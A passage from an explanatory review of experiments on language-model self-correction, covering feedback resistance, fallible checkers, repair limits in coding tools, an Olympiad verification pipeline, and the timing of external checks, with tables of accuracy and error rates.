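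The fresh attempts also show that a loop can level off simply because the model solves some problems fairly often and others almost never, so further attempts soon add little. If GPT-4 had the same 5 percent chance on every Game of 24 problem, 15 attempts would solve about 54 percent of them, but it solved 28 percent. For graph coloring, the same calculation gives 93 percent, but it solved 40 percent.

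Stechly and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose scores are a poor guide to current models. Later experiments used stronger models and, in some cases, much more helpful feedback.

### A plateau with feedback built from the true answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested Llama 3.3 70B, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. (This is a different group from the one behind *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, whose first author is also named Jiang.) The nine tasks included competition mathematics, science questions, trivia and long multiplication. After a wrong answer, the model received one of three forms of feedback:

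- a bare statement that the answer was wrong;
- an analysis by the same model, which could now see the true answer;
- an analysis by GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the true answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution.

A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The loop ran for up to ten rounds and kept every right answer.

Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then more slowly. The paper compares accuracy with a target, the estimated accuracy of a model that acted on all the feedback it received. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 percent below the target on AIME 2024, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and 3 to 8 percent below it on GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model exceeded 20 percent accuracy in a variant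 that applied the rules of base-16 arithmetic.

Detailed feedback helped much more here than in most of the GPT-4 tests. For Llama 4 Maverick, replacing the bare verdict with GPT-4.1 mini's analysis raised final accuracy by 10.6 points on GPQA, to 96.5 percent, and by 26.7 points on AIME, to 73.3 percent. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain there was eight problems. GPT-4.1 mini had access to a worked solution, whereas the programs in the GPT-4 tests reported only violations that the model could in principle have found itself. Part of the gain probably came from hints about the solution, even with the final answer masked.

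Even with an answer key, feedback can be wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that the two Claude models still made after ten rounds, and human annotators agreed with 96 percent of its labels in a sample. o4-mini attributed 63 to 100 percent of the errors, depending on the model and task, to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model failed to act on clear and accurate feedback. But on trivia and MMLU Pro, a test that covers many subjects, it attributed 25 to 31 percent to feedback that was wrong, ambiguous or irrelevant.

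The preprint tests four possible causes of resistance and finds support for none of them. Models that were more confident in their first answers, as measured by the average probability of the words they produced, did no better or worse in the end. The familiarity of a question's subject, as measured by Wikipedia page views, made no consistent difference. The number of reasoning steps a problem required had little bearing on whether a model got stuck. Different models also got stuck on different questions, rather than all failing on the same ones.

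Models tended to repeat themselves. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to the same one or two options after repeated rejections instead of trying the others. Adding more randomness in each round made the answers more varied but rarely made them correct. Accuracy improved further when the model drew 25 answers per round and the system discarded any that had already failed, but still fell short of the target.

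The plateau alone is weak evidence that models resist feedback, because GPT-4 also leveled off when it made fresh attempts without feedback. The repeated answers are better evidence, because a model that gives the same answer again has failed to use even the most basic information in the feedback, that the answer was wrong.

### The same draft and error report for different models

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem of flawed explanations by having a program list every remaining violation. They tested each model on 480 cases from each of three families of constraints. The first required exact word counts, the second required certain words in certain positions, and the third required a set number of sentences that avoided some words or kept to length limits. Across 19 models, the average success rates after eight revisions were 42, 47 and 77 percent,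 respectively. Model size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 76 percent over the three families, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, averaged 56 percent.

To test whether some models do well only because they start with better drafts, Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of models the same first drafts in 240 word-count cases. When both models started from Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B eventually succeeded in 84.6 percent of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8 percent. Llama did better with drafts from each of three other models than with its own, so its advantage came from revising.

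They then kept the draft the same and varied only the report's instruction, which gave the exact number of words to add or delete. Each model's editing patterns recurred on new texts. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too much and added too little. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when the instruction was anything from 10 deletions to 20 additions.

Depending on the family, 79 to 90 percent of failed loops contained a draft identical to an earlier one, and 49 to 71 percent ended with the same draft three times in a row. Among word-count cases that remained unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed in the next four. After adjustment for the model and the size of the current error, the estimated odds of success for a loop in which every draft was a repeat were about 5 percent of those for a loop with no repeats. Repetition is therefore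 a useful warning sign, although this comparison can't show that it causes failure.

Jiang and colleagues tested one possible cause by removing the earlier dialogue from loops that had begun to repeat. With Llama 3.1 8B, many more loops then produced a new draft, but few more succeeded. The same was true of GLM-4 9B, where the share of loops that produced a new draft rose by 49.2 percentage points and final success rose by 5.0 points, to 8.3 percent. In 868 further cases with Gemma, Qwen and Falcon models, the change in the share that produced a new draft ranged from −60.6 to +36.0 points. Final success changed by −1.4 to +6.2 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and the ninth had only 11 cases.

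### Specific corrections and "wrong, try again"

Signal Temporal Logic is a formal notation for requirements about how quantities change over time, such as the speed of a delivery robot. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) had seven Qwen models translate 500 written requirements into this notation. After each attempt, their system translated the formula back into plain English, and another model, standing in for the user, either accepted it or explained what was wrong. In one case, a projector's blackout blind had to stay closed for the next five minutes, but the first formula required only that it be closed at some moment in that period. After feedback that one instant was not enough, the translating model replaced the operator for "eventually" with the one for "always".

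To test whether the explanations mattered, Ye and Yin replaced them with a message that the formula was wrong and that the model should try again. The last column gives each model's single-attempt accuracy in their main test.

| Model | Specific correction | "Wrong, try again" | Difference (points) | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.0% | 17.5% | 26.5 | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.0% | 50.0% | 26.0 | 45.2% |
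| Qwen3.8 27B | 98.0% | 88.0% | 10.0 | 86.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 99.5% | 89.9% | 9.6 | 88.6% |

"Try again" added almost nothing to a single attempt, even though GPT-4's fresh attempts succeeded on Game of 24. The results probably differ because a Game of 24 problem contains everything needed to solve it, while a written requirement may omit a threshold or deadline that only the user knows, as 43 of the 500 did. The model can calculate for itself that an expression equals 28, so a report of the result adds nothing, but it can't recover a missing fact by trying again. Those 43 requirements make up 8.6 percent of the test, so missing information may account for much of the 10-point benefit to the two stronger models.

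Smaller models gained more, but only down to a certain size. Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest, rose only from 6.8 to 7.8 percent despite receiving an average of more than eight corrections per requirement. Qwen2.5 3B gained 30 points overall, but it failed on a requirement that set four linked conditions for a robot's delivery. It repaired one condition by the fourth round and then returned the same formula until the tenth, although every message listed the three missing conditions.

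The model that judged the translations could make mistakes, but experts confirmed 629 of 634 formulas it accepted. Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real users, who accepted a formula in 72 percent of them. The acceptance rate ranged from 7.5 percent with the smallest model to 100 percent with Qwen3.8 27B.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared feedback at several levels of detail with no feedback. They planted errors in answers to 500 hard prompts, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer once. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3 percent of the planted errors without feedback, 89.7 percent when told that a problem existed, 92.8 percent when told what the problem was, and 95.6 percent when told how to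 fix it. For Qwen3 8B, the corresponding figures were 49.2, 59.5, 65.9 and 80.8 percent, though the paper's text gives slightly lower figures for the first and last.

The same pattern appeared in 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations, after a filter removed comments that reflected only personal taste. Feedback raised the share of problems resolved from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen3 8B. These figures are less certain, because a model judged whether each problem was resolved and human annotators often disagreed with it. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 for the real conversations and 0.81 for the planted errors.

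General preference is an even less reliable measure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the problem only with feedback, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the revision made with feedback or the one made without it was better. In 54.6 percent of cases with planted errors and 34 percent of real cases, it chose the revision that had fixed the problem. An experimenter who relied on these preferences could wrongly conclude that the feedback had not helped.

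### Editing the faulty passage

Feedback usually comes in a new message, and the model has to find the passage it refers to and rewrite the whole answer. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative in which the user corrects the passage directly and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues writing from there.

To test this without human users, Choi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each wrong answer with the correct one and write a critique of the earliest serious error. For the in-place version, GPT-5-mini also edited the answer. A third version used the same edit but showed it to the model in a new message, with the earlier dialogue still visible. The table gives accuracy after nine revisions on MATH-hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and on GPQA with the multiple-choice options removed.

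| | Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-hard | Gemma 3 4B, MATH-hard | Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | Gemma 3 4B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.0% | 49.2% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Critique in a new message | 86.2% | 82.8% | 46.0% | 27.0% |
| Edited answer in a new message | 85.8% | 84.6% | 61.1% | 51.6% |
| Continuing from the edit | 92.8% | 87.6% | 69.1% | 53.2% |

In-place editing did best in all four comparisons, but for different reasons. On GPQA, showing the model the edited answer in a message was enough to produce most of the advantage. On MATH-hard with Qwen, showing the edited answer in a message did no better than a critique, and the whole gain came from having the model continue directly from the edit. The edited passages contained text by GPT-5-mini, a stronger model than either of those tested, so the GPQA gains may partly reflect its help with the solution. However, its edits were often poor,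 with only 40.6 percent judged appropriate for Gemma on MATH-hard, and a human expert might do better.

With ordinary critiques, Qwen corrected 30 percent of its wrong MATH-hard answers in the first revision and 3 percent of the remaining wrong answers in the ninth. If the correction rate had stayed at 30 percent, the convergence law would put accuracy at about 98 percent after nine revisions, instead of the 86 percent that Choi and colleagues measured.

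In a small study, 15 people who had each written at least one paper in English refined summaries of papers they knew. They rated direct editing higher than sending messages on all five questions, with the largest difference in fatigue. They gave the highest ratings to having a free choice between the two. Several preferred messages for restructuring a text and direct edits for polishing it. The ratings measure the users' experience, not the accuracy of the summaries.

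### What each repair adds in software

Programming tools often cap repairs at three or five, a limit chosen without testing. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) allowed up to ten repairs and counted the tasks completed after each. They ran four existing tools, one in two versions, and a simple baseline, each with Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini. After a failed check, the model received feedback such as compiler errors or failed tests. The table shows the average percentage increase in completed tasks over the previous step.

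| Tool and task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline, writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, writing code | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
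| LDB, translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

No repair after the fifth added more than 2 percent. Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs bring most of the achievable gain. Compounding each tool's average gains suggests, however, that a limit of three would lose the baseline roughly a fifth of the tasks it finally completed, and the other tools less than 5 percent.

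The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter show that a large first gain can be misleading. In one, the first prompt included the tests, and the first repair added 4.6 percent. In the other, the model saw the tests only after its first failure, and completions then rose almost tenfold. Much of the larger gain came from information the model could have had at the start.

Kiecker and colleagues argue that a tool's design affects repair more than the choice of model, because each tool's curve had a similar shape with all three models. But they tested only three models, all inexpensive, and ran most configurations only once. Among the 19 models in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, some stopped improving within a few revisions while others were still improving at the eighth, especially on word counts. Stopping after three revisions would have missed much of what those models could do.

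### Damage inside unfinished answers

In these experiments, the loops with correct feedback never sent a fully correct answer back for revision, so their corruption rate had to be zero. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a single revision, but the synthetic answers all had planted errors, and the annotators could not be sure that the revisions added no new errors.

An answer that is wrong as a whole can still contain correct parts, and revision can damage them. Choi and colleagues measured this on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which the model fills in a grid. After each attempt, a solver identified up to four wrong cells and gave their correct values. When the feedback came in messages, more than 90 percent of the correct cells stayed correct from one attempt to the next, though some could still become wrong in each round. Users in the study of summaries similarly complained that the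 model changed passages they hadn't mentioned and undid edits they had already accepted.

As the dialogue grew longer, the models also adopted fewer of the solver's corrections, and by the end they fixed less than 10 percent of the wrong cells that the solver had not named. When Choi and colleagues removed the older dialogue, the models preserved fewer correct cells, but Gemma and Llama fixed more of the unnamed errors. A long history can therefore lower both the corruption rate and the correction rate, and only part of this tradeoff is visible in a loop that stops at the first fully correct answer.

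## Experiments in which the checker makes mistakes

A fallible checker sends some right answers back for revision, and a loop that checks repeatedly gives the model more chances to spoil them.

Suppose a checker rejects 30 percent of right answers, and the model spoils 30 percent of the rejected ones when it tries to fix them. Out of 100 right answers, the checker accepts 70 and rejects 30, of which the model spoils 9 and leaves 21 right. If accepted answers leave the loop, the checker tests those 21 again, and by the end the model has spoiled about 11 of the original 100. If every answer stays in the loop for five rounds, the model spoils about 38 at least once.

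A false acceptance can't lower accuracy by itself, because the answer was already wrong. But if the loop continues, the model has less reason to change that answer, so it makes fewer of the corrections that might have offset right answers lost elsewhere. The error also does more damage if later steps build on it.

Most of the measurements come from self-correction, but the arithmetic is the same for an external checker with the same error rates.

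### Right answers that stay in the loop

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* describes a loop in which a model writes its reasoning one step at a time and then judges its final answer. If it judges the answer wrong, it looks for the first faulty step and resumes from the point just before it. The experiments used eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on six sets of problems in mathematics, science and common sense.

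When an answer key was used to select which answers to send back, this procedure raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percent over ordinary step-by-step prompting, although part of the gain came before any correction. When the models' own judgments were used instead, it made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

Over successive rounds, the models flagged a growing share of wrong answers, but the share of correct answers they accepted (specificity) fell sharply. In most cases, 60 to 80 percent of their verdicts were still right, so overall accuracy did not show the change.

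Part of the fall in specificity may come from selection, because the paper groups problems by the round in which they left the loop. Suppose half of a model's right answers are easy to recognize and pass 95 percent of checks, while the other half pass only 50 percent. Specificity is then 72.5 percent in the first round. Most of the easy answers leave the loop after that round, so specificity among the remaining right answers drops to 54 percent in the second, even if the model makes none of them wrong and its judgment hasn't changed.

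The researchers also tried to improve the check by collecting nine verdicts in each round. The table shows the results of sending an answer back when any verdict was negative, when a majority were, or only when all nine were.

| Rule for sending an answer back | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right first answers broken | Wrong first answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, negative | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
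| Any of nine negative | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Majority of nine negative | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine negative | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The strictest rule, which rejected an answer after any negative verdict, caught nearly all the wrong answers but broke twice as many right ones as a single verdict did. The most lenient rule protected right answers but missed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. If these average rates applied to every model, then by the break-even condition the loop would help only when starting accuracy was below 27 to 37 percent, depending on the rule.

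Majority voting made little difference. Nine independent verdicts that each caught 68 percent of wrong answers would catch about 88 percent by majority vote, but the actual majority caught only 70 percent. The models evidently tended to repeat the same misjudgments, so asking again added little information.

Most of the damage occurred when the loop ended without the model accepting an answer. Among problems where the model eventually accepted its answer, the loop made 2.5 percent of the right first answers wrong and corrected 6.4 percent of the wrong ones. Among those that reached the limit on rounds, it made 77.4 percent of the right first answers wrong and corrected 5.4 percent of the wrong ones. When the model called an answer wrong but then couldn't find a faulty step, the loop made 51.3 percent of the right first answers wrong. Restoring the first answer in these last two cases turned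 the overall loss into a gain in nearly every round.

### Wrong answers that pass as confirmed

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models on questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then judged its own answer in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers.

All six models accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how easily each model's errors passed, Jin and colleagues estimated that the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when a model judged its own error. This is a good reason to use a different model as the checker, although that model may still check poorly.

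Hiding the first answer did not help much. When the models tried a problem again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0 percent of the time. In a separate analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, a second attempt was right only 8.3 percent of the time.

Results elsewhere seem to favor a fresh start. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) had GPT-3.5 regenerate rejected answers from scratch, and average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 6.3 points higher than after three rounds of revision with Reflexion. But they used an answer key to choose which answers to replace, and the prompt included lessons from a stronger model, which may have mattered more than starting over.

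Jin and colleagues tested what happens when a model's verdicts feed back into its answers, using 696 questions per model over five rounds. They added the verdict on each answer, with its explanation, to the prompt for the next answer. Depending on the model, 75.9 to 98.5 percent of the initially wrong answers were followed by the model accepting a wrong answer at least once by the fifth round. Final accuracy fell for five of the six models, most for Qwen3-VL-8B (17.2 points), and changed by only 0.3 points for the sixth.

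The share of cases with at least one false acceptance can only rise over successive rounds, and a checker this lenient makes most of those mistakes in the first round. Across five datasets, the share grew by an average of 9 to 15 percentage points in later rounds. The final outcomes are more informative. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96 percent of initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and only 1.5 to 5.9 percent ended up right.

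These false acceptances explain why the loop corrected so little, but not why accuracy fell. For accuracy to fall, the models must have replaced right answers with wrong ones. The prompt may have encouraged this, because after reporting the verdict it asked for "a corrected answer" even when the verdict was positive.

Jin and colleagues also built a better checker, MirageCheck, which rechecks answers that the model has accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer. If one answer places an abnormality in the left lung and the other in the right, for example, the system writes a neutral question asking which side the abnormality is on. A fresh copy of the model answers that question from the image alone. Another copy then matches this observation to one of the two answers, without knowing which came first, and the system keeps the original answer only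 if the observation supports it.

In a comparison with 6,000 trajectories per method, MirageCheck cut the share of initially wrong answers that were falsely accepted from 87.7 to 42.7 percent. Accuracy started at 41.2 percent and, after five rounds, was 41.3 percent with MirageCheck and 38.6 percent with the ordinary checker. MirageCheck thus prevented the overall loss of accuracy but produced almost no gain, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't enable the model to find the right one.

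Accuracy was higher with MirageCheck in 21 of 30 combinations of model and dataset and lower in seven. Qwen3-VL accounted for about half of the total difference in accuracy. The method needed about nine model calls per question, and on one dataset it raised the false-alarm rate from 15 to 31 percent.

### A checker that runs the code

A tool can make a checker more reliable, but the checker can still make mistakes. In CRITIC, a 2023 method, the model writes a short program to solve a problem, an interpreter runs it, and the model reviews the program and its output before revising. The interpreter reports the program's result correctly, but the model still has to judge whether the program fits the question.

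In *Instruct-of-Reflection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute CRITIC's original gains to revising only answers already known to be wrong. They removed this advantage and ran GPT-3.5 for four rounds on GSM8K, with and without the interpreter. All figures in the table are percentages of the full problem set.

| Round | Self-correction: right to wrong | Self-correction: wrong to right | Self-correction: accuracy | CRITIC: right to wrong | CRITIC: wrong to right | CRITIC: accuracy |
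|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 78.3 | – | – | 78.3 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 76.3 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 75.9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 76.7 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 77.8 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 75.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 76.8 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 75.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 77.3 |

CRITIC ended 1 point below its starting accuracy. The whole loss came in the first round, and later rounds recovered part of it. CRITIC's corruption rate fell from 9.3 percent in the first round to 1.8 percent in the fourth, and its correction rate fell from 22.6 to 8.2 percent. The answers were settling down, and the loop was not becoming more likely to reject right answers. After the first round, CRITIC corrupted fewer answers than self-correction did, so the interpreter also seems to have helped in those rounds.

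The results for other models were mixed. On GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, the final accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed within about a point of their first-answer accuracy. The three Llama 2 models lost between 1.9 and 7.4 points, even though they started with more errors to fix. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 19.5 to 14.3 percent. When starting accuracy is that low, a round lowers it only if the corruption rate is more than four times the correction rate.

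### Good scores and useful advice

*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* distinguishes a checker's ability to judge outputs from its ability to improve them. Models edited figures written in TikZ, a drawing language, following instructions such as removing a shark's teeth. Each of the 100 edits had up to five rounds, and human annotators rated the results.

Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the practical checkers. When it judged its own edits using both the code and the image, it accepted 95 percent of the perfect ones, but 29 percent of all the edits it accepted were imperfect. Qwen3-VL-30B was much worse at judging its own edits, and about 70 percent of those it accepted were imperfect.

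Gemini made about 75 of the 100 edits perfectly at the first attempt, and its own advice added at most two more. A different checker gave no advice, only a score for how closely the result resembled figures that people had already rated as perfect. With this checker, Gemini made 85 edits perfectly. The loop used the score to decide when to stop, so it kept more of the correct edits and accepted fewer wrong ones early. In ordinary use, however, no such collection of figures would exist.

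Advice mattered more for Qwen. It started with 20 to 24 perfect edits and reached 33 to 36 with explanations from Gemini, but only 28 to 30 with the similarity score or with a fixed message that the edit had not been applied. The study concludes that a checker "can be a good scorer but a poor guide". The Qwen result is imperfect evidence for this, because the similarity score also agreed less well with human ratings of Qwen's edits than of Gemini's.

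The fixed message is an extreme test of false alarms, since it rejected every edit, right or wrong. It lowered Gemini's performance but raised Qwen's, so even feedback with no information about correctness could help a model that was usually wrong.

### How the task and the model change the result

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models one chance to revise their own answers. The models improved most on SAT problems, in which the model assigns true or false to each variable so that a logical formula holds. An assignment can be hard to find, but the model can check one just by substituting the values. All five models improved, and revision removed an average of 66 percent of their errors.

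The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 depend heavily on the task. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions. The last two columns give percentages of all problems.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.75 | 13.25 |
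| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0 | 8.5 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the model abandoned 77 percent of its right answers and corrected only about 12 percent of its wrong ones. Its score still rose because it had started with eight times as many wrong answers as right ones, but the gain was too small to be statistically significant.

Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern within BBEH, where revision tended to help more on the kinds of task that two other models had rated as easy to verify. But a model can still do an easy check badly. Checking a graph coloring is also simple, yet in experiments by Stechly and colleagues, the 2023 version of GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct coloring.

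A model can also revise too much. In the game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that must lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99 percent of the time, and its score fell. The other four models improved, so the problem was specific to this model and task.

Stronger models tend to gain less. The Gemini Pro models improved on all the tests, but accuracy on BBEH's multiple-choice questions rose only from 84.0 to 85.1 percent. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes. On 500 grade-school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-Chat made 30 errors and fixed 5 of them when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of its 168 errors, and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 of its 148.

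DeepSeek corrected 17 percent of its errors and the other two models corrected 27 and 29 percent, but DeepSeek had only 30 errors, so the uncertainty intervals overlap. The results over three rounds are somewhat stronger evidence. If every error had the same chance of being corrected in each round as in the single request, independently of earlier rounds, DeepSeek would fix 42 percent and the other two 61 and 64 percent. GPT-3.5 and Claude came close, with 68 and 61 percent, but DeepSeek fixed only 20 percent, which is consistent with its remaining errors being harder to fix.

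Li tracked only the answers that were initially wrong, so the experiment can't show whether revision would have helped overall. DeepSeek started with 470 right answers, and changing six of them to wrong ones would have outweighed its five corrections. GPT-3.5 started with 332 and could have changed 44 of them to wrong ones and still had a net gain.

### A fallible checker at the Mathematical Olympiad

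Repeated checking by a fallible model has also worked well. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang (2025) used it to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Choosing the best of 32 ordinary attempts had given these models scores of only about 21 to 38 percent.

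The model first writes a proof and tries to improve it. It then acts as a grader and lists any problems, separating critical errors from gaps in the justification. An optional review of this list removes invalid objections. When the model revises the proof, it is told that the grader may have misunderstood and that it should add an explanation wherever it disagrees. The system accepts a proof only after it passes five checks in a row, and stops if serious problems persist for about ten rounds.

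Requiring five passes protects against false acceptances. If a checker missed a particular error 30 percent of the time, and its verdicts were independent, a proof with that error would pass five checks in a row only 0.24 percent of the time. The protection is weaker if the checker keeps making the same mistake. In the experiment with nine verdicts, about 5 percent of wrong answers passed all nine.

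However, requiring repeated passes also makes false alarms more common. A correct proof that passes each check 90 percent of the time would pass five in a row 59 percent of the time. In the other experiment, requiring nine passes turned 21.4 percent of the correct first answers into wrong ones, so repeated passes alone are unlikely to explain the Olympiad result. The system also needs some way to keep correct proofs intact after a false alarm.

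The review of the grader's report could help in part, by removing mistaken objections before the model acts on them. The instruction to explain instead of conceding could also help, particularly with proofs, because a model can answer a mistaken objection by adding a few lines without changing the argument. On a multiple-choice question, the model can act on an objection only by choosing a different answer.

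The low starting scores also made improvement easier. If a model began with 38 percent of its proofs right, a round would improve accuracy as long as the correction rate was more than about 0.6 times the corruption rate. At 21 percent, the minimum ratio would be below 0.3. The same pipeline could therefore lower accuracy on problems that the model usually solves at the first attempt.

Six problems are too few to distinguish between these explanations. A proper test would run the pipeline on many more problems, with the review, without it, and with one required pass instead of five, and count the correct proofs each version spoiled.

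## Experiments on when and how often to check

A direct test of timing would give one model the same problems under three schedules: no outside check, one check, and a check in every round. All three would run for the same number of rounds, and the experimenter would compare the accuracy of the final answers. A brief search found no such experiment, with or without a condition in which the feedback mixed right and wrong information.

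Loops that check in every round provide part of the comparison, because their accuracy after the first round shows what a single check achieves. In the CRITIC experiment with a code interpreter, the first check lowered accuracy and later ones recovered part of the loss. *BiVerify* (2026) tests a method for correcting solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 45.6 to 65.7 percent over successive checks. The first two produced 84.6 percent of that gain, and later checks added less. Combining the method's two kinds of check corrected 51 more answers than using one kind alone, and 22 answers were damaged in each case, so extra checks do not have to cause extra damage. However, the title calls the method self-correction, so its checks may not bring in any outside information.

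These curves do not cover cases where the model keeps revising alone after its one check, or where the check comes later than the first round. If the model revises only after a check and the convergence law holds with a positive α, one check cannot beat both no checks and many. Such a result would suggest that the rates had changed or that the problems were of different kinds.

### One check in ten rounds

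DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, asked three small models to improve their own answers over ten rounds. The tasks covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection, and each model produced 48 sequences of answers, 144 in total. In half of them, the model received only its previous draft and an instruction to improve it. In the other half, the model also received the result of one external check, such as a calculation, a looked-up fact or a run of its code, in the third round, and then went back to revising alone.

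The main measure was normalized edit distance, which is roughly the share of a text that must change to turn one draft into the next. The table shows the averages without a check.

| Model | Rounds 1–2 | Rounds 6–7 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.172 | 0.071 | 58.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.143 | 0.023 | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.265 | 0.167 | 36.8% |
| All three | 0.193 | 0.087 | 55.0% |

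In the sequences with a check, the distance rose 28 percent, from 0.148 just before the check to 0.190 just after. DeVilling concludes that a model without outside information ends up rephrasing the same content, and that even one check can get it to change the content again.

Edit distance is a poor guide to accuracy. Changing a total from $37.50 to $75 alters a few characters, while rewording the explanation around it can alter hundreds and leave the total wrong. DeVilling measured correctness for arithmetic and code, and reports that correctness stayed level or fell slightly without a check. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the sequences with a check, so it can't show that the check made more answers right.

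Other features of the design also weaken the conclusion. Except at the check, the prompt told the models not to add new information, and this instruction may have kept the changes small. A model that receives a new fact will probably edit its draft to include it, and no comparison group received irrelevant text instead. Individual sequences also varied a lot around the averages. DeVilling counted a sequence as having plateaued when its average change over three rounds stayed below 0.05, and only 9 of GPT-4o mini's 24 unchecked sequences did so, or 4 with a threshold of 0.02.

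The paper recommends a check every *n* rounds and states that the study tested *n* = 3, but the models received only one check, in the third round. DeVilling acknowledges that the best frequency is an open question. He has published his code and data, so other researchers could add groups that receive repeated checks.

### Larger changes without better answers

The rebound in edit distance would matter more if larger changes usually meant better answers. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), a different group from the one behind *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, measured both the size of changes and the quality of answers in a code-repair experiment in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*. They used two historical bugs from Python packages, one involving switching between units when formatting sizes and the other a space at the end of a file pattern. A model revised its own code for ten rounds without seeing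 the tests, by which point the code was stable but still wrong. It then received one of several kinds of feedback. The table shows the average percentage of hidden tests that the code passed afterwards, over five runs per bug.

| Feedback after ten rounds | Unit bug | Pattern bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 40.0 |
| Generic | 14.3 | 40.0 |
| Mismatched | 13.7 | 40.0 |
| Report of the error | 46.9 | 52.0 |
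| Diagnosis of the cause | – | 100.0 |

Generic feedback changed the code substantially but didn't fix anything. The error report helped with the unit bug, but on the pattern bug its results ranged from a complete repair to a worse program. The diagnosis led to a complete repair in all five runs. The experiment suggests that a check can still work after ten rounds of unsuccessful revision if it identifies the problem. But Wu and colleagues did not give the same feedback after the first draft, so the results do not show whether waiting made a difference. They also chose the two bugs partly because targeted feedback produced an informative contrast, and they describe the results as case studies.

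Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, provide further evidence that changes in wording can mislead. They let groups of models talk to each other for 200 to 1,000 rounds without a topic, a goal or outside information. The models kept using new words, but the range of meanings narrowed. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature setting, which controls randomness, from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, grew about 36-fold, while the average distance in meaning from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

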